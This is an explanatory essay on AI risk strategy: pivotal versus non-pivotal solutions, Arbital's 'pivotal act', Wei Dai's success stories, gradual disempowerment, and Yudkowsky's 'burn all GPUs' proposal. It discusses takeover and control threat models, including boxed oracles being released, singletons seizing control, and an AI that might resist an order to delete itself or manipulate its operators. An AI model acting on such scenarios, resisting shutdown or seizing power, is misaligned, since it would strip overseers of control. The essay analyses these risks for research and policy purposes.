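# Pivotal and non-pivotal solutions to AI risk, and whether technical and social problems must both be solved

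## What makes an AI safety solution pivotal or non-pivotal?

Some researchers fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, could cause a global catastrophe. A technical solution to this risk is pivotal if its success would by itself get the world out of danger, and non-pivotal if the outcome still depends on what other people then do. Some proposed solutions would stop anyone from building a dangerous AGI, and others would give one safe project enough power to override everyone else. Most would only make safe AI available, and someone would still have to persuade people to use it.

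The distinction rests on two problems, one technical and one social. The *technical problem* is how to build powerful AI that does not act against its operators or humanity. Suppose a company trains an AI to run its computer network, and the AI behaves well in every test. Then it faces a situation that no test covered, such as an order to delete itself and install a successor. Nobody can tell the company what the AI will do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that many AI labs aim to build systems that surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, while no one can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

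The *social problem* is how to get everyone able to build powerful AI to build and use it safely, or not to build it. For example, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the Trump administration has announced that it will pursue global AI dominance and has shown little concern for whether a superintelligent AI would be properly aligned. A better training method does not change that attitude, but some of the social responses listed in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) might. Those responses include solving coordination problems, constraining dangerous actors and easing political tensions. Many such processes are slow, and nobody can speed them up at will.

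Much technical work aims at *intent alignment*, the property of an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives nearly the same definition for alignment "in a narrow technical sense". If a hospital asks an intent-aligned AI for a new drug, the AI will try to design it but may fail. It will try just as hard for a customer who asks for a poison, unless its makers have added some further safeguard. Intent alignment therefore solves a large part of the technical problem but does not limit who the operator can be.

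### Three kinds of solution

We can classify most technical proposals as pivotal or non-pivotal by asking whether the world would still be exposed to dangerous AGI if the proposed system worked exactly as its designers intend and every other developer and government carried on as before.

In a *preventive solution*, the technical measure itself stops others from building dangerous AGI. The usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI is used only to disable the hardware on which developers train AI (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs). Such an AI would have to be able to reach hardware in every country and do nothing else, but it would not need a full understanding of human values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, distinguishes avoiding the problem of superintelligent agents from handling it and from solving it. He argues that avoidance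 works only if nobody ever builds such agents, or if it leads to a state in which people can handle them. Disabling all AI chips would avoid the problem, but people would still have to choose between those two paths.

An *overpowering solution* is a safe AI so capable that its holder can settle the social problem without others' consent, such as a single controlling superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one project had such a system and nobody else had anything comparable, the project could ban dangerous AI everywhere and enforce the ban even if other governments objected. The technical requirements are stricter than for a chip-disabling AI, because the system would keep governing after the emergency and nobody outside it could correct an error in its goals.

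The third kind is a *non-overpowering solution*, which works only if social measures get it adopted and restrain unsafe alternatives. An example is a safe assistant whose design is open to any company. Everyone who adopts it is better off, but a firm that finds it slow or expensive can ignore it. Most of today's safety research is of this kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but develops technical approaches only to misuse and misalignment. Its methods include amplified oversight of the model during training, and monitoring and access control around the model in case the training fails. A developer that applied these methods well would have a safer AGI, but its competitors' systems would be unchanged.

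Non-overpowering solutions vary widely in how much they leave to society. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI systems that are both safe and efficient would address the most serious concerns no matter how badly society coordinates, because hardly anyone would have a reason to prefer unsafe ones. He expects any solution to need both technical and social progress, with more of one making up for less of the other. On that view, the safe assistant could be anywhere from nearly sufficient to nearly useless, depending on how efficient it is compared with unsafe AI.

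The label depends on circumstances as well as design. An intent-aligned AGI may be an overpowering solution if it belongs to a project several years ahead of all rivals, but the same system is a non-overpowering one if it belongs to one of ten evenly matched companies. People who talk about pivotal solutions often conflate prevention with overpowering. A commenter on *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* noticed that writers use "pivotal act" both for gaining control over the world forever and for keeping any other AGI from gaining such control in the foreseeable future, and suggested that prevention might be much easier.

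### Arbital's definition of a pivotal act

*Pivotal act*, a page on the former explanatory website Arbital, gives the standard account of the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote much of Arbital's material on AI alignment. The page defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and an existential catastrophe as an event that will make a large negative difference over the same period. "Pivotal" once covered both good and bad events, which left researchers without a precise word for winning moves. By late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that "upset the current gameboard" by decisively settling a win or drastically raising the chance of one.

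Arbital calls the term "guarded", which is a request to readers not to stretch it. The concern is that someone who learns their project matters less than they had hoped will look for a chain of causes by which it could still be relevant to the fate of the world. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant may be tempted to write a paper they know they can finish, on robotic trucks and unemployment, and to add that unemployment slows growth, slow growth sours relations between countries, and sour relations make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may be true, but the project would be only a small influence on the world economy, which has countless other inputs.

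A more technical example is a superintelligent AI confined so tightly that its only output is proofs of theorems its makers chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This device might be quite safe, and it might advance mathematics, which is useful in alignment research. But nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world, so starting the device would leave the danger from other AI projects unchanged. According to Arbital, MIRI would reclassify the device as a research priority if someone thought of a use for it that did change the situation.

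A deck of cards can illustrate the difference between pivotal and non-pivotal solutions. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the many other cards are lesser AI systems and events. The dealer deals until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. Companies may well sell voice assistants before anyone builds general AI, but a voice assistant is an ordinary card that doesn't stop the dealing. A joker that permanently kept all aces out of play would matter enormously, though it would not necessarily be good. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. A card that slowed the dealer by 1% would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though that would be an improvement.

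A preventive solution that works only for a limited time, such as delaying AGI by some years, is pivotal only if it is combined with a plan to remove the underlying risk in that time. People often call such a delay pivotal, but by itself it only postpones the same catastrophe. A six-year delay qualifies only if somebody has a way to remove the risk that takes six years or less.

Arbital gives two kinds of positive examples. The first is human intelligence enhancement strong enough that the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today. The second is a limited AGI that carries out assigned tasks. It might upload human minds, copying them into computers and running them at great speed; prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, in the best case only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage; or design nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these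 other results. The negative examples are an AI without human values that takes over the universe, and a brain scan so detailed that it reveals the algorithms of the cortex and quickly leads to a misaligned AI built on them. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are neither positive nor negative examples. The borderline cases are a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that brings everybody up to an IQ equivalent of at least 120.

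Several of these fit none of the three kinds of solution above. In Arbital's most developed example, an AI that understands engineering but cannot model human minds in much detail builds a device for scanning brains. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives each researcher about 27 years to think for every day outside. At least at first, the uploads don't stop anyone from building AGI or overpower anyone. They still have to solve alignment, and might fail. The act is pivotal because the researchers have practically unlimited time to check work they would otherwise have to rush, since their competitors would be equally fast. Enhanced humans would be pivotal for a similar reason. If either group produced only a cheap, safe assistant, society would still have to adopt it. "Pivotal act" is therefore a broader term than "pivotal solution",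 which here means only a preventive or overpowering solution.

Some critics would rather drop the term "pivotal" because, they argue, it puts an artificial break in a continuum and so draws people toward single heroic interventions. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection, few of them decisive. In the card game, forty cards that each add one percentage point raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 90%, yet none of the forty is pivotal. Defenders of the term answer that many helpful-sounding measures may never add up to a way out of danger, and that asking for the decisive step exposes this. Both sides can be right if the test applies to a whole plan rather than to every contribution. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, still calls for a decisive change but would have many actors bring it about.

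### Five success stories

Any safety proposal comes with a story, often unstated, about how it would help bring about a good outcome for the world. The cryptographer Wei Dai collected five such stories in the essay *AI Safety "Success Stories"* and compared their assumptions.

In the "Sovereign Singleton" story, an autonomous superintelligence takes over the world and optimises it according to some specification of human values. A "Pivotal Tool" is an AI that answers questions or performs assigned tasks. Its operators use it for one limited pivotal act, after which it waits for instructions. A "Corrigible Contender" has no long-term preferences of its own. It follows the short-term preferences of some person or group and competes with other AIs, including unaligned ones, for resources and influence. In the "Interim Quality-of-Life Improver" story, world powers agree to limit AI capabilities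 while researchers work on safety, and people meanwhile use fairly safe, limited AIs to cure diseases and solve technical problems. A project with a small lead may also build "Research Assistant" AIs and use them to widen that lead.

The table gives Dai's ratings, except for the last row, which was added to show which of the three kinds each story belongs to. "Reliance on human safety" means how much success depends on people being trustworthy and wise.

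| | Sovereign Singleton | Pivotal Tool | Corrigible Contender | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Research Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the AI | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of the safety work | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability lead required | High | High | None | None | Low |
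| Tolerates a loss of capability for safety | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Assumes strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Only a few people have access | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Kind of solution* | Overpowering | Usually preventive | Non-overpowering | Non-overpowering | None by itself |

The Pivotal Tool is preventive if its operators use it to shut down rival projects, and overpowering if they use it to seize lasting control. If they use it to upload researchers, it falls outside the scheme. The Research Assistant is a stage on the way to one of the other stories, so its classification depends on which story follows. Dai also mentions recombinations of the stories without rating them. One of these, the "Corrigible Singleton", would be a dominant AI that obeys people, so an overpowering solution does not require an AI that rules on its own judgement.

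The Corrigible Contender requires no lead, no global coordination and no restriction on access, but its column is the only one with a plain "No" for tolerating a loss of capability. An AI that has to hold its own against unsafe competitors can't be much less capable than they are. The Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool can tolerate a loss because they start with a large lead and then keep competitors from arising, and the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver can because governments hold the competitors back. Rohin Shah, the safety researcher whom Dai credits with that last story, treated the amount of coordination it needs as variable. Strong coordination might be unnecessary if the safe AI gave up little competitiveness, but the story would depend on it if powerful unaligned AI proved very easy to build.

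Dai calls the ratings for difficulty and for reliance on human safety subjective, and one reader disputed the "High" rating for Pivotal Tool's reliance on human safety. The reader imagined careful developers who would ask their AI for the means to shut down unsafe projects with as little disruption as possible, and whose success would remove the danger of human error. Another commenter replied that this was an estimate of how likely human failings were to cause trouble, not of how much the plan relies on their absence. The reply is convincing because the users of an AI that carries out any task it receives face temptation for as long as they have it, whereas the makers of a Sovereign Singleton face it mainly while they are building it.

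### Local and global solutions

Dai's table has a row for coordination, but all five stories are about what to do with an AI. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) instead considers what would make every AI on Earth safe. A local solution, such as alignment or "boxing" (confining an AI so that it cannot act on the outside world), affects one AI. A global solution ensures that no AI anywhere is dangerous. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green found that most published proposals were local. These proposals explained how to make a given system safe, but not how to prevent a dangerous one from appearing somewhere else.

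Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions by the number of AI systems that would eventually exist. There may be none, because a ban or some other obstacle prevents them; one, which keeps others from arising; or many, which police each other so that no rogue AI can take over. Humans may also become part of the AI, through augmentation or as uploads. A local solution becomes global only through some means of transfer, and they name two: an international agreement, for non-overpowering solutions, and the rise of the first AI to sole global power, for overpowering ones. They also consider selling safety methods to other developers as a product or a service. A method that let buyers give an arbitrary AI the goals they wanted would attract customers because it protects them from their own systems, and it might spread further than a published paper, but a buyer could still choose a dangerous,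 selfish goal.

"Global" and "pivotal" solutions overlap but are not the same. An enforced worldwide ban on AGI is a global solution, but it involves hardly any safety technology, so it is neither preventive nor overpowering as those terms are used here, since both refer to technical measures. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI somewhat above human intelligence that would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build something better. It falls between the preventive and overpowering categories because its purpose is preventive but it would have the means to rule the world. Turchin and colleagues report the objection that making such a system safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. They add that the proposal does not explain how the Nanny would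 come to power, by conquest or by consent, and that a peaceful route might need a world government first. A weaker version, a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban, would be much easier to engineer, but governments would have to agree on the ban first.

The table below sets the three kinds side by side.

| Kind of solution | What it must achieve technically | What it leaves to society |
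|---|---|---|
| Preventive | An AI or other tool that reliably stops everyone from building dangerous AGI, and does no unacceptable damage | Accepting or enduring the intervention; deciding how to use the time it buys and whether to build AGI later |
| Overpowering | A safe AI far stronger than any rival, under its holder's control or with goals fit to govern by | Little enforcement; the choice of holder and goals, which others may have no chance to revise |
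| Non-overpowering | A safe AI good and cheap enough that people could use it in place of unsafe AI | Getting every capable developer to adopt it, restraining unsafe alternatives and preventing misuse |

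## Why might aligning an AI not be enough to make the world safe?

Suppose a company builds an AGI that always tries to do what its operators want, and everyone agrees that it works. The world could still be in danger for two reasons. Other developers may release AGIs that obey nobody, and operators might use obedient AGIs in ways that harm everyone else. If all developers adopted the company's method, that would remove only the first danger.

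### Unsafe AI from other developers

Kaj Sotala illustrates the first danger with an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Some researchers hoped that an oracle would be safe as long as it stayed "in its box". The usual objection was that nobody can confine a superintelligent AI that tries to escape, so researchers looked for ways to give an AI the goal of staying confined. Sotala points out that even complete success would not be enough, because other people would own oracles too and might have reasons to release them. For example, a trading firm might find that a competitor's AI places its own orders while the firm's staff are still reading their oracle's advice. The laboratory with the well-behaved oracle could not stop the firm from connecting its own oracle to the market.

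Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argues that beneficial AI is a social challenge because somebody has to motivate developers to choose beneficial designs. A researcher who ignores this may spend years perfecting a design that no developer wants to use.

Another participant in the discussion replied to Sotala that everyone who had done useful work on oracles already knew this. They took it for granted that the world would end if several organisations had oracles for long. They wanted to find out whether a project with the only oracle in existence could save the world in, say, six months. Sotala answered that he had not found this in their papers, which discussed only containment and gave the impression that it would be enough. The other participant thought researchers had a motive for leaving it out, since a plan for one project to gain a decisive lead sounds too much like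 asking to run the universe.

This reply defends the researchers but concedes Sotala's point about the oracle. Under the researchers' plan, a boxed AI saves the world only if its owners use it to stop or overpower everybody else. The plan also creates a social problem, because a project that must be first has less time to make its AI safe. It can gain time only by avoiding a race, which requires its competitors' cooperation.

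Making one developer safe might do little to reduce the total risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten developers, and each has a 2% chance every year of releasing an AI that nobody can control. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody releases such an AI in five years is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one release is about 64%. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, the other nine still leave a chance of about 60%.

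| Change | Chance of at least one uncontrollable release in five years |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 60% |
| Five developers become perfectly safe | 40% |
| Nine developers become perfectly safe | 10% |
| All ten halve their yearly chance to 1% | 39% |

A mediocre safety method that all ten developers adopt therefore reduces the total risk about as much as a perfect one that five adopt. If only one developer adopts the perfect method, a single new company with the usual 2% risk brings the total back to 64%.

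Real developers hire the same people and copy each other's training methods, so a flaw that nobody has noticed could affect all of them at once. If, at the extreme, all ten fail together or not at all, the risk is 2% a year for the whole group and about 10% over five years. That is much lower than if they failed independently, but making one developer perfectly safe would not reduce it, because the other nine would still fail together. Developers also react to one another. If the safe company slows down to check its work, others may take more risks to overtake it, whereas a frightening near miss might make all of them more careful.

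It also matters which developer becomes safe. Suppose nine developers have a yearly chance of 1% and the tenth has a chance of 11%. The five-year total is again about 64%. Making a careful developer perfectly safe lowers it to 63%, while making the reckless one perfectly safe lowers it to 36%. But the companies most eager to adopt a new safety method are likely to be the ones that were already careful.

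The example so far assumes that the safe AI does nothing about other AIs. Its owners could use it to defend other people, for example by finding security holes before a rogue system does. If it stopped half of the other nine developers' dangerous releases before they did serious harm, the chance that at least one got through would fall from 60% to 36%. If it stopped nine out of ten, the chance would be about 9%. Defence that effective would do far more for the world's safety than the AI's own good behaviour, but it would have to work against systems that might be more capable than the AI.

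### Harm from AI that obeys its operator

Even if every developer adopted the method and no AI ever acted against its operator, AIs could still harm other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains why. It calls an AI *directly aligned* if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on other people, and *socially aligned* if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. Intent alignment is a kind of direct alignment, so an intent-aligned AI can impose any externality its operator is willing to impose.

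One of their examples is a man named Mark, who develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model also makes users more politically polarised. In one version, Mark is dismayed by this. The failure is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal, and he can fix it by giving the system a better one. In the other version, Mark learns about the polarisation and changes nothing. The system is doing what he wants, so the failure is one of social alignment. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, but in the second there is no technical fault for an engineer to repair, so somebody would have to give Mark a reason to care about the polarisation.

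If every operator were a perfect altruist, direct and social alignment would coincide. But Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who misjudged what society wanted would become a dictator unless some democratic process could correct the mistake. Engineers also cannot simply give an AI society's goals, because society often has no consistent set of goals. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and also C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining individual preferences except dictatorship avoids such problems in general.

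Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a weaker standard, under which an AI is socially aligned if it never contradicts the choices that society generally agrees on. Larger groups agree on fewer choices. Two competing corporations may each have an AI that serves the corporation's own workers and shareholders at its rival's expense, and most countries accept this as ordinary competition. Korinek and Balwit suggest that nearly everyone in the world wants to avoid human extinction and would object to an AI that displaced all human labour unless people had some other means of living. An operator could order an intent-aligned AI to violate either of these preferences.

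Existing laws prevent some of the harm. For example, laws against killing also forbid programming a robot to kill. But lawmakers wrote those laws for a world without such machines. When surveillance required many people, governments could watch only a few important suspects, so a law against watching everybody would have been redundant. AI makes mass surveillance practical, so such a law is now necessary. Korinek and Balwit recommend placing some rules directly on AI systems as well as on their operators. This may make enforcement easier, because a regulator can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than the private judgement of a thousand loan officers.

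Even if alignment had succeeded, far more capable systems would raise the stakes in at least three areas, one of which is coordination. A company that knows how to align its AI may still cut corners if it fears that a competitor will deploy first. If the company recognises that a badly aligned AI might obey nobody and kill everyone, including its own staff, it has a strong reason to apply the method properly. That reason doesn't apply when the AI obeys the company faithfully and the harms fall on outsiders.

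An aligned AI could also concentrate power. If it can do most human work, whoever controls it has most of the world's productive capacity and could use it to seize political power as well. Giving everyone access might not solve this, because the leading company would have to agree to share. Even if it published the model for anyone to run, the people with the most computers would still get the most out of it.

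The third area is the economy. A common proposal for supporting people who can no longer earn wages is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It is unclear why a government would keep paying people whose work it no longer needed. Countries that depend on oil or minerals often have poor institutions and high inequality, and AI might put every country in that position. Even if the countries with large AI companies supported their own citizens, they might not support people elsewhere.

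### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues generalised this economic worry in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly and no AI tries to take power. Institutions serve human interests tolerably well today because they need humans. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need living members to survive. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer have to look after people to thrive.

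The process might begin when companies replace their employees with AI because it is cheaper. The government then collects more of its taxes from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less reason to listen to voters. Citizens may demand limits on automation, but the companies can spend their new wealth on lobbying and on changing public opinion, perhaps with AI-made media. Any company or country that limits its own automation falls behind those that don't. People may see what is happening and still be unable to stop it, because pressure from other parts of society undermines a remedy in any one part.

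One of the paper's co-authors describes a scenario in which a government deploys an AGI slightly more capable than any human. Some officials want its instructions to favour world peace and others want them to favour the national interest, so it receives a muddle of both. Factions then compete to edit the instructions. Even if the AGI always follows them, it ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone outside that structure becomes permanently marginal.

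The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the paper and thinks its case is even stronger than presented. He divides the task into two phases. In Phase 1, people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they must find a stable arrangement in which competition doesn't drive humans to hand over more and more control. He doubts that people who can't agree to pause AI development could ever agree to restrain its use, which involves every firm and individual who might benefit. A co-author of the paper liked the division but warned against treating the phases as strictly sequential, since national rivalry, a Phase 2 problem, already interferes with alignment work.

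Critics accept much of this mechanism but dispute where it leads. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligned AI would concentrate power in a few human hands rather than take it from humanity as a whole. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, which their AIs could invest for them. If AIs earned income, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to humans. AIs might produce most films and books, but people with money would decide which ones succeeded. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies might number only a few dozen. Honest superintelligent advisers would warn them before they lost control, and they would have few other people to negotiate with. The essay estimates that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from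 misaligned AI.

That estimate is a guess from notes their author calls very rough, but the reasoning behind it is strong. It is hard to explain why a small group with every advantage would compete until all its members had lost. But even if the objection is right, alignment will not have made the world safe for most people if a few dozen keep control and several billion lose it.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raises a more optimistic objection. If everyone had an aligned AI to represent them, and such AIs cost no more than unaligned ones, each person could keep roughly their initial share of wealth and influence. In the comments on Mowshowitz's essay, a co-author of the paper replied that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, where each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. He was unsure, and said it depended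 on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. AGI diplomats might end an arms race between their countries, or they might compete to commit themselves to threats in advance, while countries with weaker diplomats reject any complicated settlement for fear of a trick.

The same author compared the future to a valuable forest full of monkeys, next to a city run by humans. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests. But the humans who work only for themselves get richer faster and bid up the price of forest land. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. The analogy leaves out an important advantage: unlike the monkeys, people would start out owning the city and writing its laws. They would lose that advantage only if they failed to use it in time.

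Leaders might not use good advice even when it is available. One participant in the debate pointed out that Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have consulted the best economists in the world. They would have told him that price controls would harm the country, but he either did not ask or did not act on the answer. An intent-aligned AI would be no more help than those economists to a ruler who did not want its advice.

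The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that might stop the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Yet people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their livelihoods may organise against it long before it can. Jedlička calls this upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks the most serious disruptions may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the AI itself.

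This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody fights back. But Jedlička describes how resistance could arise, not how often it would succeed. Timing would matter a lot, because a strike works only while employers still need workers. And if resistance did prevent disempowerment, politics rather than alignment would have kept people safe.

### Who already accepts that technical work is insufficient?

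Many people who work on technical safety agree that it is not enough on its own. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes technical solutions as "only half of the picture" and says that governance must complement them. It warns that without wider agreement on standards, competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing just one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. A developer can do little about such risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. Alignment would still help, since a regulator could then set a loosely worded standard and expect models to follow it.

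*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from leading Chinese universities, and staff of several governments' AI safety institutes, all in a personal capacity. The rest of the document covers only technical research, not AI policy. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means the contributors agreed that social measures are needed without having to agree on specific ones.

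Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, complained in 2025 that his field did not act on this agreement. He argued that alignment is sufficient only if no catastrophe arises from the combined effects of many systems and if the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which already reliably does what its users want, whether that is making electricity or destroying cities, so the remaining danger of nuclear war is institutional. He added that better alignment could even increase some risks by speeding up AI development and giving malicious users a more dependable tool. In his view, safety researchers should put more effort into building governments' ability to oversee AI, making developers accountable and preparing for disasters.

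One critic replied that Casper was arguing against a position hardly anyone held, since prominent alignment researchers talked about governance and competition all the time. Casper answered that he was judging people by what they worked on. The critic also thought Casper had conflated two claims, that alignment is insufficient and that further work on it is unnecessary. Casper did believe that existing alignment methods were more likely than not good enough already. The critic found this far too optimistic about future AI and compared alignment to laboratory safety in biology. It was worth inventing the strictest form of containment even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions. One group has to develop the precautions, and another has to get laboratories to use them.

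Another participant rejected Casper's picture of safety as an endless institutional struggle. He argued that AI much smarter than people would change the institutions themselves, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. He thought the dangerous period would last at most a few decades, after which today's institutional difficulties would be obsolete. This is the same disagreement as the one about AGI diplomats, and nobody has evidence from systems that capable. Even if he is right, people still have to get through those decades with the institutions they have.

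Michael Dickens argued in 2026 that funding research on the problems alignment may leave unsolved will not work if transformative AI arrives within ten years. His list of these "post-alignment problems" includes misuse, gradual disempowerment, mass unemployment, malevolent rulers, the welfare of animals and AIs, and the possibility that humanity is mistaken about ethics. Philosophers have made little progress on comparable questions in 300 years. There are many such problems, most research addresses only one of them, and failure on any one could be catastrophic. If there were five problems, each with an independent 70% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all five would be about 17%.

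Dickens therefore looks for measures that make solving all the problems more likely. He considers researching which approaches are most promising, pausing AI development, using human-level AI as a research assistant before anyone builds superintelligence, and trying to make a superintelligence solve the problems itself. Using AI as a research assistant appeals to many people because it requires no philosophical breakthroughs in advance. But Dickens expects AI to become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so superintelligence would arrive before the philosophical problems were solved unless people paused at the right moment. People would also have to act on the solutions. He notes that factory farming continues even though moral philosophers almost unanimously consider it wrong.

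One reader answered that human-level AI can solve any problem humans can, and that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are. This is plausible as far as ability goes, but someone would still have to ask for the answers and act on them. Dickens prefers a pause, though without much confidence. He points out that AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the other problems, which makes extra time more valuable for those. But most people don't care about many of them either, so humanity might not use the extra time.

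## Could a technical measure stop AGI from being built?

Even if one company aligns its own AI, other developers could still build a dangerous one. A preventive solution would use technical means to stop them. Some researchers propose using an advanced AI to disable other developers' hardware. Others propose less exotic measures, such as chips that report their location, inspections of data centres, and threats by one state to sabotage another's AI project.

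### An AI that burns all GPUs

In Yudkowsky's version of "burn all GPUs", an AI designs self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air, then find and melt every GPU on Earth. In an essay on MIRI's website, he calls this a "mild overestimate" of the power an AI would need to stop everyone else from building dangerous AGI. He believes that every act powerful enough to work is too drastic for mainstream politics, so he chose an example that he can honestly say he would never carry out.

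The AI would have to reach chips in warehouses as well as data centres, even in countries whose armies tried to stop it. Human saboteurs have managed far less. The Stuxnet computer worm attacked one type of equipment in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Its designers knew that equipment in detail, but by one estimate it destroyed only about 10% of the centrifuges.

The AI would need a definition of "GPU" that engineers could not get around. Chip designers could study the nanomachines and disguise new chips as permitted ones, and developers can also train AI on ordinary processors. A limit on computing power would be hard to define too. One sceptic remarked that a rule to destroy anything that performs more than 10^15 operations a second would need an exception for human beings. Many small computers can also work together over the internet without any of them breaking the limit.

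The more kinds of computer the nanomachines destroyed, the longer they would delay AGI, but the more they would harm hospitals, factories and supply chains. They would also have to move through cities without injuring anyone. Yudkowsky agrees that these details make burning GPUs needlessly hard to align, and he thinks a real project should choose something easier.

His standard for success is lower than people often assume. He would accept an AI that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting that far. *Minimality principle*, a short entry on AI alignment, says that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next ones from destroying the world. A plan's danger here depends on the thinking it requires, not on how alarming it looks. Melting chips may look worse than persuading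 world leaders to ban AGI, but persuasion on that scale is more dangerous in this sense because it requires a detailed model of human minds, which the AI could also use to manipulate its operators. Designers might reduce the danger further by letting the AI search for ideas only within engineering and making it ask for permission before searching across every field.

Even if the AI obeyed perfectly, its operators would gain much more than the power to ban GPUs. Nanomachines that could find and melt every GPU could probably melt tanks too. Christiano points out in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that a laboratory with enough force to restrict the world's computers could also dictate terms to every government, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. The AI would be a preventive solution only as long as its operators chose not to use it as an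 overpowering one.

### Could a weaker AI do it?

It would be much better to have an AI that was strong enough to stop rivals but too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky says that no such "pivotal weak act" exists. He calls a system *passively safe* if it lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever its goals. A sponge is passively safe, but owning one does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. His argument goes roughly as follows:

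1. Once one developer can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, others soon can as well. Yudkowsky guesses that there will be five more within two years.
2. The leading developer must therefore do something that stops all of them.
3. People cannot do this already, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. The AI has to do things that its makers could not work out for themselves.
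4. An AI with that much ability could also use it to do great harm. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars without also making it able to drive blue ones.
5. The AI is therefore safe only if its makers have aligned it. They can't perfect the alignment by trial and error on the real task, because nobody gets a thousand attempts at burning the world's GPUs.

If the argument is sound, prevention by AI is still possible, but only if alignment works the first time at a dangerous level of capability. Even Critch, who prefers a shared effort, accepts in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that nobody has found a weak act.

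Recent history supports the claim that rivals catch up quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than the leading American ones. The release surprised senior American officials, according to Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A leader whose AI did its own research might pull further ahead, but it would have to use its lead before losing it.

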